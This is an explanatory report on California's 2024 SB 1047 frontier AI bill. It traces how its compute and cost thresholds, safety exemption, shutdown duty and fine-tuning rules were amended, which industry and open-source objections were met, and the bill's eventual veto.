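# California's SB 1047: how the 2024 frontier AI bill was amended, whose objections were met, and why it was vetoed

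## What SB 1047 proposed and how its text changed in 2024

SB 1047 was a bill in the California Legislature that would have required the developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack that brings down a power grid. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Wiener and the committees that heard the bill amended it ten times before both houses passed it at the end of August, so an objection from March may concern a provision that was no longer in the bill by September. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

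In California, a bill's author is a legislator, and its sponsors are outside groups that propose it or campaign for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the nonprofit behind a one-sentence 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic policy, and Encode Justice is a youth-led group that works on AI. Trade associations, chiefly the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet and Chamber of Progress, led the opposition.

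Wiener sought a state law because joint action by the White House and Congress looked doubtful, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the first hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The staff also noted that much of the bill was familiar. The bill's computing threshold came from President Biden's executive order on AI, and seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their systems before release. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also signed the extinction statement. SB 1047 would have turned such promises into duties the state could enforce.

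### Which models and which harms

The duties fell on the developer of a "covered model". As Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined this as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, or one likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. An operation (FLOP) is a single piece of arithmetic, and the total measures how much computing went into training a model. Wiener told the Senate committee that the largest models so far had probably used about 10^25, a tenth of the threshold.

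By August the definition also included a cost threshold. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covers a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covers a model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, could have changed the operation thresholds. The dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation or by a new law.

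A "critical harm", in the final text, is any of the following that a covered model causes or materially enables:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
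- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere does not count. The list also leaves out deepfakes, biased hiring software and lost jobs, which other AI bills of the time dealt with. The February text had much the same list, but used it to define a model's "hazardous capability", meaning its capability to be used for one of these harms in a way that would be significantly harder without the model. Supporters wanted the bill to cover more harms. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, asked Wiener to drop the $500 million floor, which it thought too high and nearly impossible to test for before release. The floor stayed in every version.

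### What a developer had to do under the February text

Before training a covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". It could do so only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. A developer that made the determination certified it under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a state office the bill would have created, and was exempt from most of the remaining duties.

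The Senate committee's staff expected that most developers would be unable to make the determination in advance. Those developers could still train the model, but first they had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers, and build a way to shut it down promptly. They also had to write a safety and security protocol and follow industry best practice and guidance from the Division and the federal standards institute. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained despite these measures, they could not begin training.

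After training, the developer had to test the model and see whether it could now make the safety determination. If it still could not, the developer could release the model only with reasonable safeguards against critical harm, and only if no unreasonable risk of such harm remained. The developer then had to send the Division a yearly certificate of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It also had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves) or sustained unsafe behaviour that no user had asked for.

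Most of this depended on the safety and security protocol, which the bill defines as the documented technical and organisational protocols that a developer uses to manage a covered model's risks across its life cycle. The developer must follow them to train, operate or possess the model or give outsiders access to it. Each developer wrote its own protocol, though the February version of the bill let the Division add criteria. The protocol had to describe the tests, how they allowed for later modification of the model, the conditions for a full shutdown and the procedure for changing the protocol, in enough detail for a third party to check whether the developer was following it. The final text kept this design and also required the developer to publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full one on request. In August, the legal standard behind the protocol changed from reasonable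 assurance to reasonable care.

The bill would also have required companies that run large computing clusters to identify any customer that bought enough computing to train a covered model, keep the records for seven years and be able to shut the work down in an emergency. It would have let the Attorney General sue over violations and barred retaliation against employees who reported them.

CalCompute was the least disputed part of the bill. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, describes it as a proposed public cloud computing cluster that would have given researchers and startups low-cost access to computing power. Under the February text, the Department of Technology would have commissioned consultants to create the cluster, while under the final text a consortium would have drawn up a framework for it. In both versions,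 work could not begin until the Legislature appropriated money.

### How a California bill is amended

A California bill must pass both the Senate and the Assembly, and its text can change at almost every stage. Its author can amend it before a committee hearing, after which it returns to the same committee. Wiener did this four times with SB 1047. Policy committees, each covering a subject such as the courts or privacy, then hear the bill and can pass it with their own amendments. Before a hearing, committee staff write an analysis that quotes letters for and against the bill and explains the proposed changes. These analyses are the best evidence of why SB 1047's text changed.

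Bills that would cost the state money also go to the Appropriations Committee in each house. The expensive ones go on its suspense file, a list of bills that the committee decides in a single sitting with little public discussion, passing some, amending others and killing the rest. SB 1047 went on the Senate committee's suspense file on 6 May and came off on 16 May. It went on the Assembly committee's file on 7 August and came off on 15 August with a long list of amendments.

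After a bill passes its committees, the full house votes on it. If the second house has changed the text, the first must vote to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. Most of the debate happens before these votes. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists 55 minutes of discussion in the Assembly's privacy committee in June and 42 minutes in its judiciary committee in July, but only 15 minutes on the Assembly floor and two at the Senate's concurrence vote.

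The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. CalMatters (2024) reported that Newsom vetoed nearly 16 percent of the roughly 1,200 bills the Legislature passed in 2024. Overrides are rare and require a two-thirds vote in both houses. SB 1047 received 48 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, where an override takes 54.

### The ten amended versions

The dates and votes below come from the official history reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The August changes follow Tech Policy Press (2024), which listed them when the bill left the Appropriations Committee. Each vote is listed with the version of the bill that was in print when members voted.

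| Version (2024) | Amended by | Main change | Vote on this version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | (as introduced) | | |
| 20 March | Wiener | Protection for developers who make, and promptly report, a good-faith error about a model's safety | Senate Judiciary, 2 April: 9–0 |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary | Common definition of AI; "in 2024" deleted from the size test | |
| 16 April | Wiener | "Systems" becomes "Models" in the title | Senate Governmental Organization, 23 April: 11–0 |
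| 30 April | Wiener | Interim wording (see 5 June) | Senate Appropriations, 16 May: 5–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations | Interim wording (see 5 June) | **Senate floor, 21 May: 32–1** |
| 5 June | Wiener | Cumulative since early April: $100 million cost test; "limited duty exemption" in place of the safety determination; limits on the shutdown duty | Assembly Privacy, 18 June: 8–0 |
| 20 June | Assembly Privacy | Exemption abolished; outside audits compulsory from 2028; new board over the Frontier Model Division | Assembly Judiciary, 2 July: 9–1 |
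| 3 July | Assembly Judiciary | Enforcement and whistleblower protection, the subjects Wiener had agreed to rework with this committee | Assembly Appropriations, 15 August: 11–3 |
| 19 August | Assembly Appropriations | Division removed; reasonable care; narrower penalties before harm; no criminal perjury; new fine-tuning threshold | |
| 22 August | Assembly floor | Last changes; the text that both houses passed | **Assembly floor, 28 August: 48–16; Senate concurrence, 29 August: 30–9** |

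One senator voted against the bill in May and nine voted against it in August, after the Assembly had removed the new regulator and much of the power to punish developers before any harm occurred. These votes don't show that the amendments won nobody over, because the Assembly also made the bill stricter in places, by requiring audits and removing an exemption, and a roll call doesn't record senators' reasons. Finding out whether a change met an objection requires reading the letters and the committee analyses.

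### What counts as a concession

A change in the text counts as a concession only if an objector had asked for it in a dated document, the later text includes all or part of the request, and Wiener or a committee gave the objection as the reason for the change.

Several amendments did not answer opponents' objections. An April amendment removed the words "in 2024" from the size test because they were left over from earlier drafting, according to a footnote in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. Another amendment made audits compulsory, which the Future of Life Institute, a supporter of the bill, had recommended.

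The June amendment to the shutdown duty partly met an objection from CalChamber, which had complained that developers would be held responsible for uses of their models that they could not control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the 18 June hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), quotes the complaint and then explains the amendment, which excludes copies outside the developer's control from the duty. The amendment did not meet CalChamber's further request that liability rest with the user who intended harm.

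The test probably undercounts the objections that were met, because legislators settle a good deal in private and an opponent may get what it wanted without anyone recording why. Tech Policy Press notes that the August amendments came "after industry engagement", which suggests a link, but tying any single change to a request still requires a statement from Wiener or a committee.

Whether the objector then changed its position on the bill is a separate question, as is whether it changed its mind about the danger. Two opposition letters from the spring, both quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, took different views of the danger. Chamber of Progress said the threats the bill addressed had "no basis in reality". The coalition led by CalChamber objected that a test based on size would miss "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". A better-drafted size test might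 have answered the coalition's complaint, but not Chamber of Progress's.

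## Which models owed duties: the size test and the safety exemption

In the spring of 2024, two rules determined whether a developer owed duties under SB 1047. A size test identified the covered models, and an exemption freed a developer from most duties if it could certify that its model was harmless. Wiener rewrote the size test on 5 June, mainly to reassure start-ups. Two weeks later the Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption, partly because CalChamber had argued that it was impossible for developers to use. Both rules had depended on what a model could do, but after these changes only the computing power and money spent on it mattered.

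### The size test before June

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 16 April, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A similarity clause added models trained with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect them to do at least as well on common benchmarks (standard performance tests) as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

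The Senate Judiciary Committee had deleted "in 2024" from the operation count, but the words stayed in the similarity clause, where they fixed the level of performance a model had to reach. This mattered because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If a model trained in 2027 with, say, a third of 10^26 operations matched a 10^26 model of 2024, the similarity clause would have covered it even though it fell below the operation count.

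SB 1047 covered models based on their size, regardless of their purpose. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) contrasted the bill with Colorado's, which regulates AI by business sector or application. On 3 April, the day after the Senate Judiciary hearing, CalChamber objected that SB 1047 regulated the technology rather than its high-risk uses. Changing the threshold could not meet this objection, because any size threshold regulates the technology.

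### The $100 million floor

The objection that changed the size test concerned small companies. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, written in the week of the June amendment, reports that unnamed critics worried many models might soon pass 10^26 operations. They also worried that the similarity clause might, over time, catch smaller models with similar general ability, even if those models did worse on any given benchmark.

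Shortly before the amendment, Wiener told a town hall that a covered model would also have to cost at least $100 million to train, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. He explained, "We're not looking to cover startups". Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the bill's sponsors, told the same audience that the definition targeted a very small number of companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on their models.

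The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) deleted the similarity clause and covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing was worth more than $100 million. Salaries and data did not count towards the $100 million. Developers had to value the computing at average cloud market prices, so a company with its own cheap chips could not stay below the threshold by counting only what it had paid.

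This is a borderline concession. Wiener gave the worry about start-ups as his reason, and MultiState traces the amendment to feedback from industry groups, but it doesn't identify a group that had asked for a dollar floor. CalChamber is unlikely to have asked for one. Its coalition had complained in the spring that a size test would overlook small but malicious models, and the June amendment left more small models uncovered. At the privacy committee's hearing on 18 June, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), CalChamber's Ronak Daylami was still objecting to "arbitrary thresholds".

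The $100 million threshold gave strong protection to start-ups that trained their own models. A company whose largest training run cost $99 million had none of a developer's duties, however capable the model. An opposition witness, a scientist from a San Diego weather-forecasting company, conceded at the hearing that the bill would not cover the company's model. The witness argued instead that small companies would suffer indirectly, because they build on large models that might disappear if someone misused them, and that a weather company might itself spend $100 million on training one day. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, CalChamber welcomed recent amendments on open-source models but remained concerned about the impact on start-ups. The threshold could not settle this dispute, which was now about how the burdens on covered companies would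 affect smaller ones.

### What the floor gave up

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who favoured the stronger bill, objected in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (thezvi) that the new test would shrink the bill's reach, because falling prices would let a developer buy more and more operations for $100 million without being covered. He pointed out that its reach had previously been set to grow as developers got more performance from each operation.

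A covered model must use more than 10^26 operations, and those operations must cost more than $100 million at market prices. The real threshold is therefore the larger of 10^26 and $100 million ÷ *p*, where *p* is the market price of one operation. Mowshowitz cites rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older Nvidia chip. At $110 million, the $100 million floor makes no difference. At $70 million, it raises the real threshold to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and if the price then halves, to about 2.9 × 10^26.

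Even so, Mowshowitz hoped that the practical loss would be small. He reasoned that the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million, so a developer spending that much in 2026 would be behind the frontier and could have claimed the safety exemption anyway. This is persuasive for an expensive model that has fallen behind, but it does not address a cheap model that matches a dangerous one. The developer of such a model would have owed the full set of duties under the April text and none under the June text.

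The privacy committee's staff knew that a fixed threshold would go out of date. In their analysis for the 18 June hearing, they wrote that it was possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to. They also considered that 10^26 models might turn out to be harmless, in which case testing them rigorously would make no sense. The committee therefore gave the Frontier Model Division power to change the operation count by regulation from 2027. Any new figure had to reflect the scientific literature and accepted standards, and identify the models that posed the greatest risk.

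However, the Division could not change the dollar floor, so it had little power over cheap models. At Clark's lower price, a 10^25 model costs about $7 million, so lowering the compute threshold to 10^25, the figure in the European Union's AI Act, would not have brought that model under the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the Legislature might have to revise the floor if 10^26 models became both cheap and dangerous. Inside Global Tech notes that the final text kept this limit.

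Policy writers still use training compute to define which models count as frontier. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) calls compute a workable proxy but argues that definitions must change over time and focus on capability, which is roughly what the similarity clause would have provided.

### The exemption and the catch-22

On 16 April Wiener renamed the February text's "positive safety determination" the "limited duty exemption". He also changed "shall" to "may", so that a developer could skip the pre-training assessment and accept the duties. To qualify for the exemption, a developer still had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability.

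The April text also let a developer claim the exemption if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model already considered safe, and would have no greater general capability. The model used for comparison could be another exempt model, or one that was too small for the bill to cover and "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. Mowshowitz thought this dealt very well with false alarms, since a company behind the frontier only had to point out that it was behind. But a company training the most capable model yet had no safe model to compare it with, and would have had to predict what its own model could do.

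CalChamber objected to the standard of proof from the start. Developers had to certify their determination under penalty of perjury, but CalChamber wrote on 3 April that the certainty required was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". The 5 June amendment partly met this objection. A developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model lacked hazardous capabilities, and the Legislature added that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

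Another June amendment made the exemption easier to apply. Read literally, the original definition of a hazardous capability compared each new model with a world without covered models, so a model no more dangerous than those already on the market might still have counted as hazardous. The amended definition compared it instead with a world where exempt covered models were available. Mowshowitz, who was dismayed by the cost floor, welcomed this as a fix for one of his main worries about the bill.

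The same amendment damaged the shortcut, apparently by accident. Wiener deleted the similarity clause, the only part of the definition of a covered model that mentioned benchmarks, but the exemption still referred to the benchmarks "relevant under" that definition.

None of this satisfied CalChamber, which described a catch-22 in its next letter. A developer had to determine before training whether its model would be free of hazardous capabilities, but it could find out only by testing the trained model. CalChamber concluded that the bill "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether".

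A developer without the exemption could still train its model under the bill's safeguards, then test it and claim the exemption, so CalChamber was wrong to conclude that the bill would ban such training. But as CalChamber argued and the Senate Judiciary staff had also expected, a developer at the frontier could seldom know enough to claim the exemption in advance. The fear of a ban also had some basis, because the bill barred training while an unreasonable risk remained, and applying that rule meant judging a model that did not yet exist.

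### The committee's answer on 18 June

The privacy committee's staff accepted the objection. In their analysis, they quoted the catch-22 passage at length to explain why the exemption put developers "in an impossible position". They also argued that, because the bill treated models above a certain size as inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely on their developers' word. The committee's amendments abolished the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had to write a protocol and carry out a risk assessment. Wiener accepted the change at the start of the hearing.

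This meets the test for a concession because CalChamber had objected on the record, the committee gave the objection as a reason for its amendment, and the amendment removed the requirement that CalChamber had called impossible. But the amendment also made the bill stricter. CalChamber had objected that developers could not obtain the exemption, and the committee responded by removing the exemption. Daylami told the committee that CalChamber was still reviewing the amendments. She called them the most substantial so far and said they made the list of requirements more straightforward. But CalChamber remained in "strong opposition", and she complained of "impossible pre-training requirements", in particular the duty to be able to shut a model down. Committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said she knew that opponents might not like the bill's direction but hoped that they could now understand it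 and comply with it.

Removing the exemption added to the burden on developers of harmless models. A company that spent $150 million on a model weaker than existing safe ones could previously have certified that fact and avoided most of the bill's duties. Now it had to meet all of them unless the Division raised the threshold. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and takes no position on legislation, estimated the testing burden for the committee. According to CalMatters' transcript, he said that gathering early evidence that a current model lacked such capabilities took weeks and cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and several million. That is a single-digit percentage of the cost of a $100 million training run and a modest sum for a company of that size, but it covers only the tests, not the bill's other duties.

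The table applies three versions of the bill to four invented models, priced at Clark's figure of $70 million for 10^26 operations.

| Model | 16 April text | 5 June text | 20 June text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 operations, $35 million; performs like a 10^26 model of 2024 | Covered, unless exempt | Not covered | Not covered |
| 1.2 × 10^26 operations, $84 million | Covered, unless exempt | Not covered | Not covered |
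| 2 × 10^26 operations, $140 million; weaker than models known to be safe | Exempt from most duties | Exempt from most duties | All duties |
| 2 × 10^27 operations, $1.4 billion; more capable than any earlier model | All duties, unless the developer could exclude hazardous capabilities | All duties, unless the developer could give reasonable assurance | All duties |

In April the bill would have placed duties on the capable $35 million model and largely excused the weak $140 million one; by 20 June it did the reverse.

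The committee also changed the definition of "developer". The old definition excluded anyone who was "a computing cluster", and the staff asked whether OpenAI would cease to be a developer if it bought a cluster and trained its next model there. The new definition covered whoever trained the model, including by fine-tuning an existing covered model using more than a set amount of computing. The old text had exempted copies of a covered model from most duties without saying who had to own them, so a developer could have avoided them by copying its model to different hardware. The committee extended the duties to copies.

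The committee also dropped the rule that a harm counted only if it would have been significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The staff wrote that under this rule, the bill might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since its creator could just as easily have used a knife. The committee replaced the rule with a narrower exclusion for harm from publicly accessible information.

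The most important clarification concerned release. The text of 5 June required a developer to "refrain from initiating" public or commercial use of a model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The staff cited Merriam-Webster's definition of "refrain", holding oneself back from an impulse, and concluded that the clause arguably required a developer only to try its best not to release the model. The amended text provided that a developer "shall not" use or release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it could cause or enable a critical harm. With the exemption gone, this ban applied to every covered model.

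The same amendments deleted the clause that barred developers from training a model while an unreasonable risk remained, and instead required them to take reasonable measures against such risks. This removed more of the catch-22, because the bill's flat prohibition now applied only once a developer had a finished model to examine. The staff's otherwise detailed commentary on the amendments does not discuss the deletion, and Daylami did not mention it at the hearing.

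Opponents outside the Capitol saw little progress. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, which examined the next printed version, acknowledged that the bill now had a $100 million threshold but said it "does little else". Its main complaints were about criminal liability and open-source models, which neither the threshold nor the removal of the exemption had addressed.

### When a developer had to specify its tests

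A smaller version of the catch-22 lasted until August. Under the 20 June text, a developer had to identify in its safety and security protocol, before training began, the specific tests that would give reasonable assurance that the model posed no unreasonable risk. The developer no longer had to know the results in advance, but it still had to choose tests for a model that might turn out to have unforeseen abilities.

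The Assembly Appropriations Committee's amendments required developers to record and keep their specific tests before deploying a model, rather than before training it. Nathan Calvin, writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that testing can be iterative and a developer may be unable to specify its tests at the outset. He credits the August amendments in general to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers, but doesn't say who asked for this one. The reasoning is close to CalChamber's, but this time the change made the bill easier to comply with. Developers would still have to adopt a protocol before training, so they could not put off planning for safety until the model was finished.

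## Open-weight models: shutdown, fine-tuning and downstream harm

An open-weight model, which many people in 2024 called open source, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A company that keeps the weights private and runs the model on its own servers can watch for misuse, bar a customer or withdraw the model, but if it publishes the weights, it gives up this control over every copy that other people make. SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against critical harm, so companies that published weights wanted to know how far their duties would extend after publication.

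In July, with the bill before the Assembly, Meta published Llama 3.1. *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, called the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, by far the most powerful open-weight model yet. It also said that start-ups, academics and people who want to run a model on their own devices value open-weight models. The dispute was mostly about Llama's successors, since the bill's size threshold was well above any model that existed in June.

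### The case against duties for other people's copies

Jeremy Howard, who runs the research company Answer.AI and created the fastai software library, sent the bill's authors a personal submission on 29 April titled *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024). In June, Answer.AI published *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), which traces the bill's problems to the words "deploy" and "release", neither of which the bill defined. The article defines release as making a model's weights and code available, and distinguishes this from deploying a system. SB 1047 did not make this distinction, and its pre-release duties applied before a developer made a covered model available for commercial or public use, whether by selling access or by publishing the weights.

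Other opponents argued that developers cannot control how others use their models. In joint comments, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which all develop or host open-source software, compared a model to a word processor, whose maker cannot give reasonable assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They thought it just as unreasonable to expect control over what people do with an open-source model, and warned that any attempt would seriously harm users' privacy. The AI Alliance, in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, asked Wiener to limit developers' obligations to situations they control. The group wrote that otherwise liability for downstream uses would make open sourcing "unviable", and smaller companies would lose the models they build on.

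Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in open-source developers, added on 2 August that the industry had no standard measures of AI safety. This strengthens the objection, because a developer that published its weights would take on a risk it could neither monitor nor end, without knowing in advance which precautions a court would consider sufficient. It could avoid much of that risk by keeping the weights private, so the bill might deter a developer from publishing even a harmless model.

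### The supporters' reply

Supporters agreed that developers cannot control published weights, but saw this as a reason to take more care before publishing them. According to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the 18 June hearing, independent experts can examine open models, unlike closed ones, but anyone with access to a model's code and parameters can easily alter it for harmful purposes.

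In *Guide to SB 1047* (thezvi), written after the August amendments, Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody can shut down every copy of an open-weight model or take it off the internet if it turns out to be dangerous. He had argued in June that safeguards on open models are "trivial to undo". He wrote that if a developer could not take reasonable care to stop its model from enabling a catastrophe, the weights might stay private, and should. In his view, the bill would burden open models more than closed ones only to the extent that they were more dangerous.

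Mowshowitz's reply works for a dangerous model. It is weaker for a harmless model whose developer can't easily show that it is harmless, and deterrence would do the most damage in that case. How much weight to give each case depends on how likely large models are to be dangerous. Understanding AI similarly wrote that if large models do not pose existential risks, SB 1047 "seems like overkill".

### Whose copies a developer had to shut down

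The bill required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model. Until June, this meant stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person", a term that included any individual or company. Read literally, this definition required a developer to be able to switch off the model on a stranger's laptop, which no developer could have done after publishing the weights.

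The bill's 5 June text replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a large computing cluster. It also excluded models that people had received under a licence that was neither discretionary nor individually negotiated, such as a typical open-source licence. Mowshowitz thought the bill had always meant this and that the amendment only made it unmistakable. Developers also no longer had to report safety incidents involving copies outside their control.

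CalChamber called the licence clause "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and the exclusions insufficient. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this complaint and, on 20 June, simplified the definition of a full shutdown to mean stopping a covered model, its training, or all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, and that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

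Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the phrase "controlled by a developer" in this wording applied to derivatives but not to covered models, and argued that developers would therefore have to shut down covered models wherever they were. The gap was probably narrow, because the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the limit already applied to a copy on someone else's computer. In August the Legislature closed the gap by adding "controlled by a developer" to the line on covered models. The amendment gave the firm what its letter implied it wanted, but Calvin's overview of the August amendments does not mention the change, so it can't be counted as a documented concession.

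The firm also argued that developers would have to put kill switches in all their models, because they could not know before training whether a model would be covered. This argument is less convincing, because a developer planning to spend around $100 million on computing would know roughly how large its model would be.

Operators of large computing clusters could still have shut down some copies outside a developer's control. The bill's final text would have required them to be able to cut off the computing resources of any customer that used enough to train a covered model, including resources used only to run one. Neither this duty nor the developer's own shutdown duty would have covered such copies on smaller systems.

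### When a fine-tuned model became someone else's responsibility

Legislators also had to decide who was responsible for a model after another company trained it further. Before 5 June, a model built on a covered model remained its derivative unless someone had trained it "entirely independently". Even if a company downloaded a covered model and spent more on further training than the original developer had, the result would still have been a derivative. Mowshowitz considered this the bill's biggest problem, because a developer that published its weights might be fully liable for unrelated models that others later built on them.

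Wiener had met people from the open-source community in the spring and said in May that he was considering a new definition of derivative models. Under the 5 June text, a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. The developer also had to give fine-tuners enough information to tell whether they had passed that threshold. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, had suggested essentially the same fix, so the change addressed concerns from supporters as well as opponents.

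Chamber of Progress made the opposite objection to the bill's treatment of derivative models, arguing that it favoured the largest existing models, and the models built on them, over new models that start-ups trained from scratch. By June this objection was much weaker, because the $100 million floor exempted most start-ups that trained their own models.

On 20 June the privacy committee replaced the 25% threshold with a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who used at least that much computing to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties. The two thresholds were equal for an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For larger models, the fixed figure made the fine-tuner responsible after less fine-tuning. For a model trained with 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold fell from 5 × 10^26 operations of fine-tuning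 to 3 × 10^25.

The committee's staff still doubted that the rule could work. The developer of a model just above the size threshold would have to guarantee that it stayed safe after fine-tuning with nearly a third of the original computing power, and the staff wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." OpenAI said that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. The staff compared this with the 13 trillion tokens used to train GPT-4 according to leaked specifications, which they warned might not be entirely reliable.

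If computing rises in proportion to the number of tokens, 30 percent of GPT-4's training would be 3.9 trillion tokens, almost 20 million times the 200,000 it took to change a model's behaviour. The comparison shows how much an outsider might alter a model before responsibility passed. It does not show that 200,000 tokens could make a safe model dangerous, because a change in behaviour is not the same as a dangerous new ability. The committee's remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division revise the threshold from 2027 as evidence accumulated. Until then, developers would have been subject to a threshold that the staff doubted.

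### The $10 million floor and a worked example

In August the Legislature added the $10 million floor, so a fine-tuner had to meet both a cost threshold and the operation count to become a developer. Calvin wrote that the change was meant "to further protect the open-source ecosystem". Andreessen Horowitz had complained two weeks earlier that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". The firm did not propose a figure, but the amendment met its complaint in substance, and the bill's sponsors gave a matching reason for it.

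Suppose a company spends $150 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then publishes its weights. The table shows how much another company would have to spend on fine-tuning before it took over responsibility, if cost is proportional to the computing used. The last column assumes computing has since become ten times cheaper.

| Text | When responsibility passes | Cost at the original price | Cost at a tenth of the price |
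|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5 June | Never | None | None |
| 5 June | Above 25 percent of the original operations | $37.5 million | $3.75 million |
| 20 June | At 3 × 10^25 operations | $22.5 million | $2.25 million |
| August | At 3 × 10^25 operations, if they cost more than $10 million | $22.5 million | $10 million |

After the August amendment, a fine-tuner had to pass both a compute threshold and a $10 million cost threshold. At the original price, $10 million would buy only about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, too few to pass the compute threshold, so the amendment did not lower the line from $22.5 million to $10 million.

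Two start-ups might fine-tune the published model, one spending $4 million and the other $12 million. The first sum buys about 3 percent of the computing used to train the original, and the second buys 8 percent. At the original price of computing, neither start-up becomes a developer under any version of the bill, so the company that published the weights is responsible for both modified models. If computing falls to a tenth of that price, the $4 million start-up becomes a developer under both June texts but not under the August text, because it spends less than the minimum set in August. The $12 million start-up becomes a developer under all three.

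The $10 million floor would therefore have mattered only once 3 × 10^25 operations cost less than that, or if the Government Operations Agency lowered the operation count. Mowshowitz expected prices to fall that far by January 2027. Within the open-source community, the floor would have helped only companies that modified published models. Whenever it kept a fine-tuner from becoming a developer under the bill, the original developer would have remained responsible for a more heavily altered copy.

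Another August amendment had the same effect. A person would become a developer only by doing the full threshold amount of fine-tuning alone. The reason, Calvin noted, was that a downloaded model might already have undergone an unknown amount. If five companies each spent $5 million fine-tuning the example model in turn, they would together pass 3 × 10^25 operations, but none would become a developer. Calvin expected courts to stop companies that deliberately split the work to avoid the rule.

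The final text also appears to contain a drafting error in its definition of a derivative, which includes a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. On a literal reading, the $4 million start-up's model would be neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative, and the original developer might not be responsible for it at all. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this. Mowshowitz read the bill as holding the original developer responsible for models below the threshold, and a court might have read the dollar figure as part of the description of the threshold. But the wording left room for a dispute over the lightly modified copies that worried both sides.

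### Harm that a model "materially enabled"

The August amendments also narrowed the harms a developer could be responsible for. The 20 June text counted a critical harm if a covered model or its derivative had "caused or enabled" it. The final text changed this to "caused or materially enabled" and counted a harm only if the developer had caused or materially enabled it by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. It also excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software, unless the model had materially contributed to that software's ability to cause the harm.

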